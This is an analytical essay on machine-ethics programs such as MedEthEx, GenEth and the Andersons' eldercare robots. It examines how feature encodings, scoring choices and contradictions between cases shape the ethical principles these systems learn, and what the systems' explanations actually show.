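In the middle row, a health worker should try again whenever the levels of harm and benefit add up to at least 2, whichever duty they come from. In the last row, a large loss of benefit alone is enough to justify trying again, but severe harm alone isn't. All three patterns fit the four verdicts, and the kind of rule MedEthEx learns can express each pattern. So Ross's ranking came from the program's preference for fewer bounds, since the training cases don't support that ranking over its opposite.

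If the ethicist had counted the cancer patient's loss of a few months of life only as a harm, and not also as a lost benefit, his case would have been one of the two open cases, and the training verdicts would have settled all 18. Ross's ranking would then have followed from the cases, since some harm alone would justify trying again, while some benefit alone, as in the virus case, would not.

Suppose instead that the ethicist had counted the months only as a large benefit. Six monotone patterns would then remain, and these three clauses would fit all four verdicts:

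- Δ respect for autonomy ≥ 3
- Δ beneficence ≥ −3 and Δ respect for autonomy ≥ −1
- Δ beneficence ≥ 3 and Δ respect for autonomy ≥ −2

This rule doesn't mention harm, so under it a doctor should accept the refusal of the man with high blood pressure even if it will probably lead to a severe stroke. The story about the cancer patient and the verdict on it are the same in all three versions.

The published advice in the two open cases is probably right. Most people would want a doctor to talk again to a man who is risking a stroke because of a rumour, and the Andersons say that ethicists agree with the principle in all 14 cases outside the training set. In 12 of those cases, the ethicists' agreement supports the monotone assumption, because that assumption and the four verdicts allowed only one answer. In the other two, it supports the program's preference for fewer bounds. Any evidence for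 Ross's ranking comes from the ethicists' approval of those two verdicts.

### Two men who refuse an antibiotic

The principle's largest division is between refusals that are fully autonomous and those that aren't. Moving a refusal from one group to the other changes the advice in seven of the nine possible combinations of harm and benefit.

A conference paper that the team published in the same year as the magazine article pairs the religious man with the man who refuses the same antibiotic out of an irrational fear. Only one score differs:

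| Patient and action | Non-maleficence | Beneficence | Autonomy | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Religion: try again | 2 | 2 | −1 | |
| Religion: accept | −2 | −2 | 2 | preferable |
| Fear: try again | 2 | 2 | −1 | preferable |
| Fear: accept | −2 | −2 | 1 | |

Suppose a second ethicist thinks that neither refusal is fully autonomous and gives both men a 1 for accepting. Accepting then has the differences (−4, −4, 2) in both cases, but it is right for the religious man and wrong for the frightened man. A rule that uses only the differences has to treat the two men alike, so no such rule, monotone or not, can fit both verdicts. Giving both men a 2 leads to the same contradiction.

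If the ethicist instead counts the fear as fully autonomous and the religious belief as not, the rows differ again, but no monotone rule can match the verdicts, because the doctor would have to accept the less autonomous refusal and challenge the more autonomous one. Of the four ways to score the two men, only the published one is compatible with the verdicts.

An ethicist who is sure of both verdicts therefore has to score the religious refusal as more autonomous than the fearful one in this format. MedEthEx could not have learned a rule from these verdicts under any other assumption, so it can't provide evidence that this one is true.

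The assumption is open to dispute. In its favour, a long-standing belief is part of how someone has chosen to live, and he would probably still endorse it next year, while a fear may disappear after a conversation with a doctor. Against it, the frightened man may know exactly what he is risking, and the religious man may have grown up in a community that would reject him for taking medicine. Under the team's own conditions for autonomy, pressure from other people is a constraint, just as irrational fear is.

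In *Algorithms for Ethical Decision-Making in the Clinic*, Meier, Hein and colleagues (2022) describe another medical-ethics advisory program they built, METHAD, which instead asks about a patient's decisional capacity. By the standard they cite, patients have capacity if they can communicate a choice, understand the relevant information, appreciate the medical consequences and reason about treatment. An assessor could reasonably decide that both men meet this standard. METHAD also allows ratings of "marginally" and "moderately" capable, between "not capable" and "fully capable", though Meier and colleagues call this experimental because clinicians usually make a yes-or-no judgment.

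MedEthEx's principle is at least explicit that its advice depends on whether a refusal is fully autonomous, so a doctor who reads it knows to ask this about the frightened man. But doctors who disagree about the answer can't use the principle to settle it, because they need the answer before they can apply the principle.

### Three replies

Supporters of MedEthEx could reply that it was only a first demonstration. In the interview *Towards Moral Machines* (Anderson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021), Susan Leigh Anderson says the team began with refusals of treatment because "the ethics is clear" in such dilemmas. She also expects that, for the foreseeable future, autonomous systems will work in particular domains with a limited number of relevant features. This is a good answer to the complaint that 18 cases are too few, but a less convincing defence of the team's conclusions. The 2006 article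 presents the principle as a philosophically interesting result that supports both Rawls's method and Ross's ranking, and Anderson repeats both claims in the interview. The demonstration shows that a program can turn a few verdicts into a readable rule, but it gives little support to the claim about Ross.

Needing few cases is also an advantage, since ethicists agree on only a limited number. METHAD shows what can happen without strong assumptions. It takes 20 inputs for each case and learns the strengths of connections between them, such as how much a patient's capacity should affect the advice. Its database had 69 cases, mostly from textbooks. In early tests it did badly on competent patients who refused very beneficial treatment, such as Jehovah's Witnesses who refuse blood transfusions. On a scale from 0 (strongly against treating) to 1 (strongly in favour), its recommendations for these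 patients were 0.3 to 0.6 higher than the answers Meier and colleagues had supplied. In many of the training cases, treatment offered a large gain in life expectancy with few side effects and was recommended. METHAD had not learned that a patient's autonomy could override these benefits. The researchers reduced the error by adding variations of the cases in which autonomy was decisive.

MedEthEx needed only one religious refusal to get all such patients right. The monotone assumption and the choice to describe autonomy by a single score saved the team a lot of work, and in this case they produced the answer that most ethicists accept. But an error in that one verdict or its autonomy score would also spread to all such patients. Anderson and Anderson criticize decision trees, another method for learning rules, because the rule they got from one covered fewer cases outside the training set.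 Covering more cases is useful if the extra answers are right, but no ethicist has given those answers.

The best defence of a principle that owes most of its content to the encoding is that the encoding is expert knowledge too. An ethicist knew that more harm is a stronger reason to speak up and that fear can undermine a decision. It would be foolish to make a program rediscover this from examples, and Anderson and colleagues chose inductive logic programming partly because it lets them supply commonsense background knowledge. This defence of the principle seems right, but if the encoding contributes as much as the verdicts do, it deserves the same scrutiny. The team looked for consensus on the verdicts and drew on published bioethicists as well as its own ethicist to establish them. The 2006 article doesn't report any comparable check on the scores.

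### Why larger domains are different

The format fixes about 90% of the verdicts here, but that share depends on the dilemma and the cases chosen. In MedEthEx's dilemma, harm and benefit always favour trying again, and autonomy always favours accepting. Many pairs of cases are therefore easy to compare, because one gives at least as much reason to try again on every duty. The religious refusal fixed nine verdicts because it has the most severe harm and the largest benefit on the scale, whereas a fully autonomous refusal with nothing at stake would have fixed only its own verdict.

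Assisted driving has five duties, and any of them except autonomy can favour either action. If taking control always scores two steps lower on autonomy, as it does in all six published cases, the differences on the other four duties can combine in 9 × 5 × 9 × 9 = 3,645 ways on the published scales. The monotone assumption and the six verdicts determine the verdict for only 760 of these, about 21%, compared with 16 out of 18 for MedEthEx. The verdict in the case with the bale of hay adds nothing to the total. Taking control does at least as well on every duty in that case as it does in the case with the pedestrian, so the pedestrian verdict already implies it.

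In the other 2,885 combinations, the learned clauses go beyond what the verdicts imply, often too far. In 2,575 of the 3,645 combinations (about 71%), each action meets a clause, which produces the same kind of tie as in the case of the driver swerving around a person. MedEthEx's principle never produces a tie in its 18 cases.

Many of the 3,645 combinations may never occur on a road, so these percentages don't predict how often a real car would face a tie. They also don't show that GenEth learned more from its cases than MedEthEx did. When the format fixes fewer verdicts, the rest have to come either from ethicists judging more cases or from the program's preference for loose bounds.

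## Adding a feature when two cases contradict each other

GenEth's designers can reply directly to the charge of hidden judgment. The program starts with no features, and the ethicist has to extend the representation whenever two cases with the same feature values receive opposite verdicts. The verdicts therefore help build the representation, and the process reveals the judgments behind it one at a time.

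### From a fixed list to a dialogue

Anderson and Anderson described this plan in 2009, after MedEthEx. They would assume only that every dilemma involves at least one duty, and a program would work out the rest with ethicists. *A Prima Facie Duty Approach to Machine Ethics* (Anderson and Anderson, 2011) presented this kind of dialogue as a way to learn features, duties and principles, and GenEth followed three years later. Anderson and Anderson credit the computer scientists Alan Bundy and Fiona McNeill with the idea of a representation that changes as cases arrive.

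If two cases are ethically identical, an action can't be right in one while the comparable action is wrong in the other. So if both verdicts are correct, the cases must differ, either in a feature that only one of them has or in the degree of a feature they share. A program can detect the contradiction because the cases are rows of numbers. This is an advantage over many statistical learners, which would treat one of the two cases as noise. GenEth can't produce a complete and consistent rule until the ethicist changes something.

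In 2009 the Andersons also hoped that the process would test Ross's view of morality. If it found only one duty, that duty would be absolute, and if it found several that could conflict, Ross would be right that duties are prima facie. But the result depends on who answers the program's questions. In the 2021 interview, Michael Anderson remarks that utilitarians might regard net good as the only relevant feature. A utilitarian ethicist could always score the preferable action higher on net good, so her cases would never contradict each other. The program would then find one duty from her answers, but several from those of a follower of Ross.

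### Speeding to hospital and speeding without an excuse

None of the features in the published driving example came from a contradiction. The ethicist added the speed limit and imminent harm when entering Case 3, in which the driver is speeding to hospital, because both seemed relevant. With only the collision, lane and autonomy features, Case 3 would have had the same row and verdict as Case 1, which was to leave the driver in control. The first contradiction would have come with Case 5, in which the driver is speeding for no apparent reason and the car should take over. Its row would have been (0, 0, −2), the reverse of Case 1.

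Suppose the ethicist had then added only the speed limit, with one level of violation. That separates Case 5 from Case 1, but not from Case 3. Collision and lane make no difference in either speeding case, which leaves two columns:

| Case | Δ autonomy for taking control | Δ speed limit for taking control | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding to hospital | −2 | 2 | leave the driver in control |
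| Speeding without an excuse | −2 | 2 | take control |

The ethicist could add prevention of imminent harm, on which taking control does worse in the hospital case. Call this the harm repair. Alternatively, the ethicist could widen the speed scale and score the driver without an excuse as speeding more seriously. Call this the speed repair. Each allows a rule that fits both verdicts:

| Repair | Hospital: Δ for taking control | No excuse: Δ for taking control | A rule that fits |
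|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | autonomy −2, speed 2, harm −2 | autonomy −2, speed 2, harm 0 | Δ harm ≥ 1 or (Δ speed ≥ 1 and Δ harm ≥ −1) |
| Speed | autonomy −2, speed 2 | autonomy −2, speed 4 | Δ speed ≥ 3 or (Δ autonomy ≥ −1 and Δ speed ≥ −3) |

With the harm repair, the hospital driver keeps control because his passenger needs help. With the speed repair, the passenger doesn't matter and the hospital driver keeps control because he is going more slowly. The difference shows up in new cases:

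| New case | Harm repair | Speed repair |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly over the limit, no excuse | take control | leave the driver in control |
| Far over the limit, on the way to hospital | leave the driver in control | take control |

These answers don't depend on which clauses the program learns. After the harm repair, speeding still has only one level, so the slight speeder has the same row as the original driver without an excuse. After the speed repair, he has the same row as the original hospital driver. The contradiction showed that autonomy and one level of speeding weren't enough to describe the two cases, and both repairs fix that.

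The published scores include both changes, a difference on harm in Case 3 and a larger difference on speed in Case 5. With both changes, the six training verdicts no longer imply an answer to either new case. The published principle gives the same answers as the harm repair because its speed clause sets a bound on harm. If that clause instead required only a speed difference of at least 3, the principle would still fit all six verdicts, but both new cases would end in ties.

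The published evaluation offers some support for the harm repair. One question was about a driver mildly exceeding the speed limit. If the project's ethicist scored this as 1 for taking control and −1 for leaving the driver alone, GenEth's answer was to take control, and a majority of the five ethicists agreed. The evaluation had no question about a driver racing to hospital far above the limit.

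### More ways to remove the clash

The ethicist could also widen the autonomy scale, on the grounds that someone taking a passenger to hospital has a stronger claim to be left alone. MedEthEx similarly uses scores to distinguish between the two men who refuse an antibiotic.

The same numbers in a new column can stand for different features. Case 5's description includes the phrase "no discernible mitigating circumstances", so the ethicist might add mitigating circumstances as a feature instead of imminent harm, again scored in favour of leaving the hospital driver alone. The choice matters for a man speeding to see his mother before she dies. Arriving sooner won't prevent any harm to her, so both actions score 0 on the harm feature and the car takes over. On the mitigating circumstances feature, he plausibly gets the same score as the hospital driver and keeps control. The column's name doesn't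 affect how GenEth learns from the first two cases, but it guides how people will score the next one.

The speed repair works only if the driver without an excuse was going faster than the hospital driver. If the hospital driver was faster, the two rows would differ, but no monotone rule could fit them, because the car would have to take over for a small gain in keeping to the limit and not take over for a larger one, with the same loss of autonomy. The ethicist would then need to add another feature or change the autonomy scores.

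A poor repair can also cause a new contradiction later. An ethicist who chose the speed repair might enter the case of the driver who speeds slightly without an excuse and decide that the car should take over. That driver's row is the same as the hospital driver's, so GenEth would detect the contradiction and the ethicist would have to reconsider. This is a good answer to the worry that the first repair is arbitrary, but it requires someone to think of a case that the repairs treat differently. GenEth's built-in suggestions are meant to refine the current principle, not to compare it with the principle another repair would have produced.

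Adding later cases also doesn't ensure that anyone revisits the earlier ones. Case 6, with a pedestrian ahead, would probably prompt the ethicist to add a harm feature even after widening the speed scale. The hospital case could keep a zero in the harm column, because the wider speed scale already separates it from Case 5 and a rule could still fit all the verdicts. The passenger's need would remain unrecorded, even though the harm column could represent it.

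### Changing a verdict

The Andersons' argument applies only "if the original determinations are correct". An ethicist could instead remove the contradiction by changing one of those determinations. Perhaps the car should take over from the hospital driver too, since he is putting other people at risk and could have called an ambulance. Or perhaps a car should never take over just because someone is speeding. Either change gives the two identical cases the same verdict, so the program no longer needs a new feature to distinguish them.

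A contradiction between two cases can't show whether a verdict or a description is at fault. An ethicist who is committed to the list of features can therefore keep it unchanged by giving up a verdict, and GenEth's interface allows people to edit or delete cases. Giving up a verdict is legitimate under Rawls's reflective equilibrium, but it is less attractive for GenEth, which is supposed to learn only from verdicts on which ethicists agree. Both speeding cases were in the published evaluation, and most of the five ethicists accepted both verdicts, so there is some reason to keep them.

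### Finding out where ethicists disagree

In 2009 the Andersons thought it "very possible" that describing dilemmas by features and degrees would settle some disputes of the time. They claim that GenEth shows whether ethicists in the remaining disputes disagree about features, degrees or weights.

This is plausible where the representations can be compared. If two ethicists described the speeding cases separately, and one used a column for harm while the other used a wider speed scale, anyone could see the difference. The ethicists might not notice it in conversation, because they agree on both verdicts. This would be a useful tool even if nobody put the resulting rule in a car.

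Degrees and weights are harder to tell apart. GenEth has no weights as such, only lower bounds. Suppose an ethicist objects to the published principle because the car takes over from a driver who is slightly above the limit. She might say that such a small violation should be scored 0. The driver's case then looks like Case 1, and he keeps control. Or she might accept the −1 but say that a violation at that level shouldn't outweigh his autonomy. If she enters that verdict, a rule with a stricter bound on speed can fit it along with the six training verdicts, and he again keeps control.

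GenEth can display the numbers an ethicist enters, but if the driving scores have no written definitions, she may not know whether she disagrees about how strongly a feature is present or about how much it should count.

### Features that nobody asks for

A missing feature causes a contradiction only if someone enters two cases that differ in that feature, match on everything else and have opposite verdicts. If nobody does, the feature stays off the list.

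One example is whether the driver is drunk. Suppose a drunk driver is going slightly over the speed limit and, as in Case 1, avoids an object by moving into a clear lane. The ethicist says the car should take over because he is drunk. With the published scores for speeding, taking control meets the principle's speed clause and leaving him alone meets no clause, so the principle already gives the right answer and the ethicist has no reason to add drunkenness as a feature. If the same man stays within the limit, his row is identical to Case 1 and the car leaves him in control. This second version would produce a contradiction if an ethicist entered it, but not if a car met it on the road, because no ethicist would be there to give a verdict.

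Contradictions also become less likely to reveal a missing feature as the representation grows. When GenEth had three duties with differences from −2 to 2, it had 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 possible rows. The final driving scales allow 9 × 5 × 5 × 9 × 9 = 18,225. Two cases are then much less likely to have identical rows, and an incidental difference, such as a little speeding, can hide the difference that matters.

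If ethicists all overlook the same consideration, their verdicts can stay consistent indefinitely. For example, if none of them considers the pedestrians along the route to hospital, they will keep giving the same verdict on drivers who rush there, and no contradiction will show that a feature for pedestrians is missing.

In the interview, Michael Anderson says that the full set of relevant features is probably not infinite. He expects machines to make mistakes and hopes they will learn from them, as people do. A finite set would make the task more manageable, but the ethicist's list could still be incomplete even when no cases contradict each other.

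### Which way a duty points

Once a feature is on the list, GenEth must also determine whether more of it is better or worse. The published test can get this backwards, as it did in Case 2. The test works when the preferable action does better on the feature, but in an ethical dilemma the preferable action usually does worse on at least one feature.

If Case 5 came first, the test would yield a duty to maximise keeping within the speed limit and a duty to minimise respect for the driver's autonomy. The hospital case would yield the opposite duty for autonomy, and the 2014 paper doesn't specify how to settle such a conflict. Suppose the duty to minimise stood, and the ethicist also added harm. A rule could still fit both speeding verdicts:

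Δ prevention of imminent harm ≥ 1 or (Δ minimising respect for autonomy ≥ −1 and Δ prevention of imminent harm ≥ −1)

Under this rule, the car would take control from a driver who was doing nothing wrong, because doing so would do better on "minimising respect for autonomy" and no worse on harm.

An ethicist would very likely stop this, because GenEth's confirmation window displays the features of a case and their corresponding duties, and few people would approve a duty to minimise respect for autonomy. A simple case like Case 1, in which the actions differ only on autonomy, would also expose the mistake, because no monotone rule could fit it while the direction was wrong. But the ethicist would be relying on moral knowledge, not on the conflict case, to make the correction. The wrong direction would be easier to miss for a feature such as how much a care robot interacts with a resident.

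### Concepts invented by the learner

In GenEth, the ethicist has to think of the missing feature. Some programs that use inductive logic programming try to create new concepts themselves, which researchers call predicate invention. *Predicate Renaming via Large Language Models* (Gentili, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a program that has to define "grandparent" when given only who is whose mother or father. The program can invent a relation that covers both, which people would call "parent", and then define a grandparent as a parent of a parent. But it gives the invented relation a placeholder name such as "inv". Gentili and colleagues note that such placeholders make rules hard to understand, and they used language models to suggest names.

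Language models can now propose the concepts as well. Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ADVENT*, built a system that first checks whether the existing concepts allow any useful generalisation. If they don't, a language model suggests new ones, with names and definitions. The logic programming language Prolog runs each definition on some of the examples, and the model revises it based on the results. The system can therefore look for new concepts without waiting for two identical cases with opposite verdicts.

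Yu and colleagues tested it on nine types of poker hand, which they disguised as trains so that the models couldn't rely on their knowledge of poker. Each card became a carriage with a shape and a load. Without invented concepts, the logic program learned six of the nine hands when the cards had fixed positions and none when they didn't. When language models invented concepts, the average success rate across seven models was 58%. It rose to 73% when the models criticised their own suggestions and to 80% when Prolog checked them.

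*Satisfiability Modulo Theory Meets Inductive Logic Programming* (2025) comes closer to the form of GenEth's rules because it combines invented relations with numerical thresholds. In one kind of task, whether someone is active depends on being connected, through an intermediate person, to somebody whose influence score is above a certain level. Without the ability to invent relations, the program could express this connection only in the simplest task. With that ability alone, it found the connection but set the threshold poorly. A program with both abilities could in principle learn that only the person who received a promise can release someone from it, and how large a harm justifies breaking it.

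But these programs build new concepts out of facts they already have. Yu and colleagues supplied three basic predicates, for the carriages, their shapes and their loads. If GenEth has only autonomy and speed for the two drivers, it can't construct a concept for the passenger's need for a doctor. A learner would need a fuller record of each case. Case 3's description mentions a passenger and a GPS destination set for a hospital, so a program with those facts could invent a concept that separates the two drivers.

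The system could also invent more than one feature that fits the cases. "Speeding with a passenger" and "speeding to a hospital" both fit, but they give different answers for a driver who is alone and bleeding on the way to hospital. Yu and colleagues could tell whether their system had found the right concept because poker has rules, and they counted a trial as successful only if the learned rule matched them. For the two drivers, the learned concept can only be checked against further verdicts.

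*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes the claim that language models solve predicate invention as "a research programme rather than a completed result". It adds that formal checks can show that a new concept is consistent with stated premises, but not that it matches a real regularity in nature. Scientists can test for that match by experiment. For a moral feature, the comparable test is whether ethicists find it relevant when they consider more cases, so a better language model wouldn't remove the need for their judgment.

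Predicate invention could still help GenEth's ethicist, who may stop after thinking of one repair. When two cases clash, a language model could propose several features, a logic program could discard those that don't fit the verdicts, and the ethicist could compare what the remaining features imply for new drivers. The ethicist would need to read each feature's definition as well as its name, because a feature called "justified speeding" sounds like the right reason to leave the hospital driver alone even if its definition only checks whether the car has a passenger.

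## Where scores come from in use, and what an explanation shows

An ethicist scores the training cases once, before anyone uses the system. Every later patient, driver or care-home resident needs new scores, and the ethicist usually isn't there to supply them. Anderson and Anderson say a system can compute these scores from data that someone enters, sense them from its surroundings, or ask a user for them. Their programs include an example of each method. The scoring also has to account for time and probability, the "meta-features" that the Andersons keep out of the principle.

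### Asking the doctor

In MedEthEx, a health worker answers questions about the patient in ordinary language. The interface converts the answers into scores for both actions, so the user never has to learn the scales. It then applies the principle and returns its advice with a justification.

For autonomy, the health worker answers branching questions about the three conditions for a fully autonomous refusal, which concern understanding, outside pressure and inner constraints. If the patient meets all three, accepting the refusal scores 2, and otherwise it scores 1.

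Suppose a woman refuses a hip operation. She understands the risks, but her son has told her that he can't look after her while she recovers. The doctor has to decide whether this is pressure or just a fact about her life. If it is pressure, her refusal isn't fully autonomous, and since going without the operation will do her some harm, the advice is to try again to change her mind; otherwise, the advice is to accept her refusal. Only the doctor enters an answer, and the same doctor recommended the operation. A doctor convinced that she needs it may be quicker to judge the son's remark to be pressure.

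Three conditions that can each hold or fail give eight combinations, of which one produces a 2 and the other seven produce a 1. The score therefore doesn't record which condition failed, although the doctor's next step depends on it. A patient who has misunderstood needs an explanation, one whose family is pressing her needs a private conversation, and one in severe pain may need pain relief before anyone asks her anything. MedEthEx advises trying again in all three situations. A reviewer who later sees only the scores can't tell which of these problems the doctor found at the bedside.

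The questions are still better than a blank box for a number. They can remind a busy doctor to consider whether pain is affecting the patient's decision, and they put the disputed point in words the patient could understand and answer.

### A doctor's entries and a clock

The second route involves calculation. Anderson and Anderson (2010), in *Robot Be Good*, describe how they programmed Nao, a humanoid robot from the French company Aldebaran Robotics, to remind patients to take medicine. They believe it was the first robot to rely on an ethical principle to choose its actions. Nao can walk to a patient, bring the medicine, and email an overseer if the patient doesn't take it. The overseer, typically a doctor, makes five entries in advance:

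- the time to take the medicine
- the maximum harm that could occur without it (none, some or considerable)
- the number of hours until that harm occurs
- the maximum good to expect from it
- the number of hours until that good is lost

Nao then raises or lowers the duty scores of its actions as time passes. Anderson and Anderson describe the change as a function of the maximum and the number of hours, both in this article's account and in their 2015 paper, but neither text gives the function. The simplest candidate is a straight line:

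level after t hours = maximum × t ÷ hours until the maximum

Suppose "some" is scored as 1 and "considerable" as 2. The level counts in favour of notifying the overseer and equally against not notifying, so the duty difference is twice the level. The principle comes from MedEthEx, with notifying in place of trying again. One of its clauses favours notifying if the difference on non-maleficence is at least 1 and the loss on autonomy is at most 2.

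Now suppose that a resident ignores every reminder and that the harm would take eight hours to reach its maximum. The result depends on whether the robot uses fractional levels or rounds them down to whole numbers like the ones in MedEthEx's training cases:

| Harm entered | Notifies after (fractional levels) | Notifies after (whole levels) |
|---|---|---|
| None | never | never |
| Some | 4 hours | 8 hours |
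| Considerable | 2 hours | 4 hours |

Either way, a doctor who changes "some" to "considerable" halves the wait. Rounding matters as much. If harm is rounded to whole levels and the doctor has chosen "some", the robot emails the doctor at the hour when the harm reaches its maximum, which is too late to prevent it. A programmer could easily decide whether to round without thinking of it as a moral question.

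Under this formula, the timing depends only on the ratio of harm to hours. The system sends an email at the same moment for considerable harm after 16 hours as for some harm after eight. A doctor might reasonably want to hear about the more serious danger sooner, if only to have more time to talk to the resident.

Probability isn't among the five entries, even though the Andersons assign it to this stage. The overseer enters the maximum harm that "could" occur. Missing one dose of a blood thinner could lead to a stroke, but usually it causes no harm. Two doctors could agree on every medical fact and every clause of the principle and still enter different values. One who takes the instruction literally will enter "considerable", and with fractional levels the robot will email after two hours. One who enters the likely outcome will choose "none", and the robot won't email on account of harm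 at all.

The overseer also has to decide whether a medicine prevents harm or does good. The clause for benefit requires a difference of at least 3. "Some" benefit never exceeds 2, so a resident can ignore a reminder about it indefinitely without triggering an email. If levels can be fractional, "considerable" benefit lost over eight hours triggers an email after six.

In the Andersons' 2015 paper, an imagined day in the life of the robot EthEl shows how easily a medicine can shift from a matter of beneficence to one of non-maleficence. A resident puts off a medicine designed to make him more comfortable, and EthEl accepts this because only a low-level duty of beneficence is at stake. Later, he ignores a second reminder. A doctor has indicated that he will soon be in much pain without the medicine, so EthEl fetches a nurse to avoid violating non-maleficence. Yet comfort and freedom from pain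 are nearly the same thing. If the doctor had entered the medicine in Nao as "some" benefit, nobody would have come no matter how long the resident waited.

### The missing question about autonomy

None of the five entries concerns the patient's autonomy. The robot's principle in Anderson and Anderson's *Robot Be Good* also omits MedEthEx's condition that the refusal isn't fully autonomous. Under this principle, the robot should challenge a patient's decision whenever accepting it would fail to prevent harm or would severely violate the duty to promote the patient's welfare.

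This could just be a simplification for magazine readers. But if the robot uses MedEthEx's clauses, it can email the overseer only when the refusal isn't fully autonomous. Otherwise sending the email would be three steps worse on autonomy, and no clause would allow it. Nobody enters anything about autonomy, so the program must treat all patients alike in this respect. To send any emails, it has to treat every refusal as less than fully autonomous, including that of an adult who has thought carefully about a medicine and decided against it. The article says it assumes the patient is an adult and competent.

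This has a decent defence. Someone who ignores a reminder may have been distracted. Emailing a doctor also intrudes less on the patient than having a doctor press them, and the doctor can then find out why the patient refused. Still, a designer has made a general decision about autonomy that MedEthEx leaves to a health worker who has met the patient.

The philosopher Catrin Misselhorn (2019), in *A Softwaremodule for an Ethical Elder Care Robot*, objects that residents have no say in the Andersons' system and calls it blind to the needs and moral values of the individual. This is too harsh about needs, because the overseer can make different entries for each patient and medicine. But it is fair about values, because Nao treats two residents with the same prescription the same way, even if one is anxious about her health and the other hates being watched.

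Misselhorn proposes a training phase in which the robot presents the user with scenarios, such as deciding how often to intervene when someone isn't moving, and builds a profile of the user's values from the answers. It would keep adjusting the profile as the user evaluated its decisions. This would let users make some of the moral judgments that affect them. But some old people, she notes, ask for little because they feel useless to society. She suggests interviews and focus groups so that designers don't simply record such preferences. Designers would still have to write the scenarios and decide which values to test.

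### Forty-two scores

The third route starts from sensors. *A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot* (Anderson, Anderson and Berenz, 2018) describes a later system, tested in simulation and on a physical robot. Inputs such as battery level, movement, spoken replies and camera images help determine the scores, along with input from an overseer.

Anderson, Anderson and Berenz, in *Toward Ethical Autonomous Systems*, list ten perceptions that lie between the sensors and the scores. Two are about the battery, which can be low or full. Three are about medicine: whether a reminder is due, whether the robot has given it, and whether the patient has refused. Three more are about whether the patient shows persistent immobility, is engaged, or isn't interacting. The last two record that the robot has warned the patient and that the patient ignored the warning. From these, the robot fills in a table with a score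 for each of its six actions on each of its seven duties. In their worked example, the scores are these:

| Duty | Charge | Remind | Engage | Warn | Notify | Seek task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honour commitments | −1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Maintain readiness | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Minimise harm | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Maximise good | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| Minimise non-interaction | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
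| Respect autonomy | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −2 | 0 |
| Prevent immobility | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The principle then ranks reminding above the other actions. The scores fit a moment when a reminder is due and the robot has no sign that anything is wrong with the patient.

If each perception is either true or false, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. Many are impossible, such as those in which the battery is both low and fully charged, but the designers still need a rule that supplies 42 scores for each possible combination. The perceptions involve judgments too. Somebody has to decide how long a person must sit still before the immobility is "persistent", and a resident who is sitting still to read might disagree with that decision. When the resident in the EthEl story says he will take his medicine later, the robot treats this as a postponement. If a designer had classed "later" as a refusal,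 the robot would have acted differently that afternoon.

Reminding the patient scores −1 on doing good, the same as charging the battery. Only seeking a task scores 1. So although the duty is to maximise good to the patient, in this example the scores distinguish only between looking for someone to help and doing anything else. Reminding wins because it honours a commitment, and the principle has to rank this above doing good:

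| Reminding compared with | Δ commitments | Δ readiness | Δ good | Δ autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charge | 2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Engage | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Warn | 2 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Notify | 2 | −1 | 0 | 2 |
| Seek task | 2 | 0 | −2 | 0 |

In the two accounts of EthEl's day, from 2010 and 2015, the robot reminds a resident to take his medicine because this satisfies the duty of beneficence, which is also what most people would say a reminder is for. If the designers had given reminding a 1 for doing good, it would have tied with seeking a task on that duty and scored higher on commitments, so the principle would have had no conflict to settle. There may be a good reason for the −1. Perhaps the robot counts the medicine's benefit only once a delay puts it at risk. But someone who read the table without knowing this would conclude that the robot puts promises ahead of patients' welfare,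 even though EthEl performs the same action for the patients' welfare.

### Why telling someone costs two

Warning the patient scores −1 on autonomy, and notifying an overseer scores −2. The ranking makes sense, because a warned patient can still take the medicine and keep the matter private. The list of duties doesn't include privacy, so notifying may score one point lower on autonomy because it passes information to someone else.

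The lowest score on MedEthEx's autonomy scale was −1, for trying again. If notifying had scored −2 in the first robot and not notifying had still scored 1, the difference would have been −3, and the robot could never have emailed anyone. If the later robot's other autonomy scores were similar, this is part of the reason it needed its own principle.

In the published example, warning and notifying have the same scores on the other six duties, so warning ranks ahead only because of a one-step difference on autonomy. If someone changed the −2 to −1, the two actions would tie, and the principle would have no basis for preferring either. Anderson and Anderson allow a robot to choose any of several equally preferable actions, so in a similar situation where these two tied for first, it might email the doctor without warning the patient.

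This suggests another explanation for the score. The designers may have wanted the robot to warn people before reporting them, and chosen a score that produced that order. That would be a sensible way to build a robot, but it would mean that the order came from the designers' decision and not from respect for autonomy.

### Tracing an email back to its reasons

Anderson and Anderson regard explanation as one of the main advantages of explicit principles. They say someone can find the clauses that selected an action, trace each clause to the cases it came from, and use those cases "and their origin" to justify the action by analogy. GenEth stores the necessary links in a database, which connects each case to its features, those features to duties, and the case to the clause it satisfies.

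Suppose that Nao emails a doctor four hours after a resident first ignored a reminder, and the resident asks why. With MedEthEx's clauses and the straight-line formula, the trace goes like this:

| Step | What a reviewer finds | Reason available |
|---|---|---|
| Action | The robot notified the doctor | It met a clause of the principle |
| Clause | Δ non-maleficence ≥ 1 and Δ respect for autonomy ≥ −2 | The program built it to fit a training case |
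| Training case | A man with incurable cancer refuses chemotherapy because he believes he is cancer-free | Ethicists agree that the doctor should try again |
| Training score | Trying again scores 1 for preventing harm | A published definition, and the team's comment that he would die sooner |
| Current score | "Some" harm over eight hours, with four hours gone | None beyond the doctor's entry |

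The first four steps are better documented than most decisions people make about each other. A critic can dispute the definition of harm or point out that a few months of life also counted as a benefit. But the resident probably wants to know why missing her own tablet counts as some harm, rather than hear about a man with cancer. The record for that step contains only the word "some", with no reason given.

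The analogy can also be poor. Taking over from the driver to avoid a pedestrian satisfies the clause that requires a harm difference of at least 1. Three of the six driving cases satisfy the same clause: the pedestrian, the bale of hay, and the driver speeding to hospital, where the right answer was to leave the driver in control. Under the rule, all three are equally good precedents, because the preferable action in each does better on preventing harm. But citing the hospital case would puzzle a driver who asked why the car had braked.

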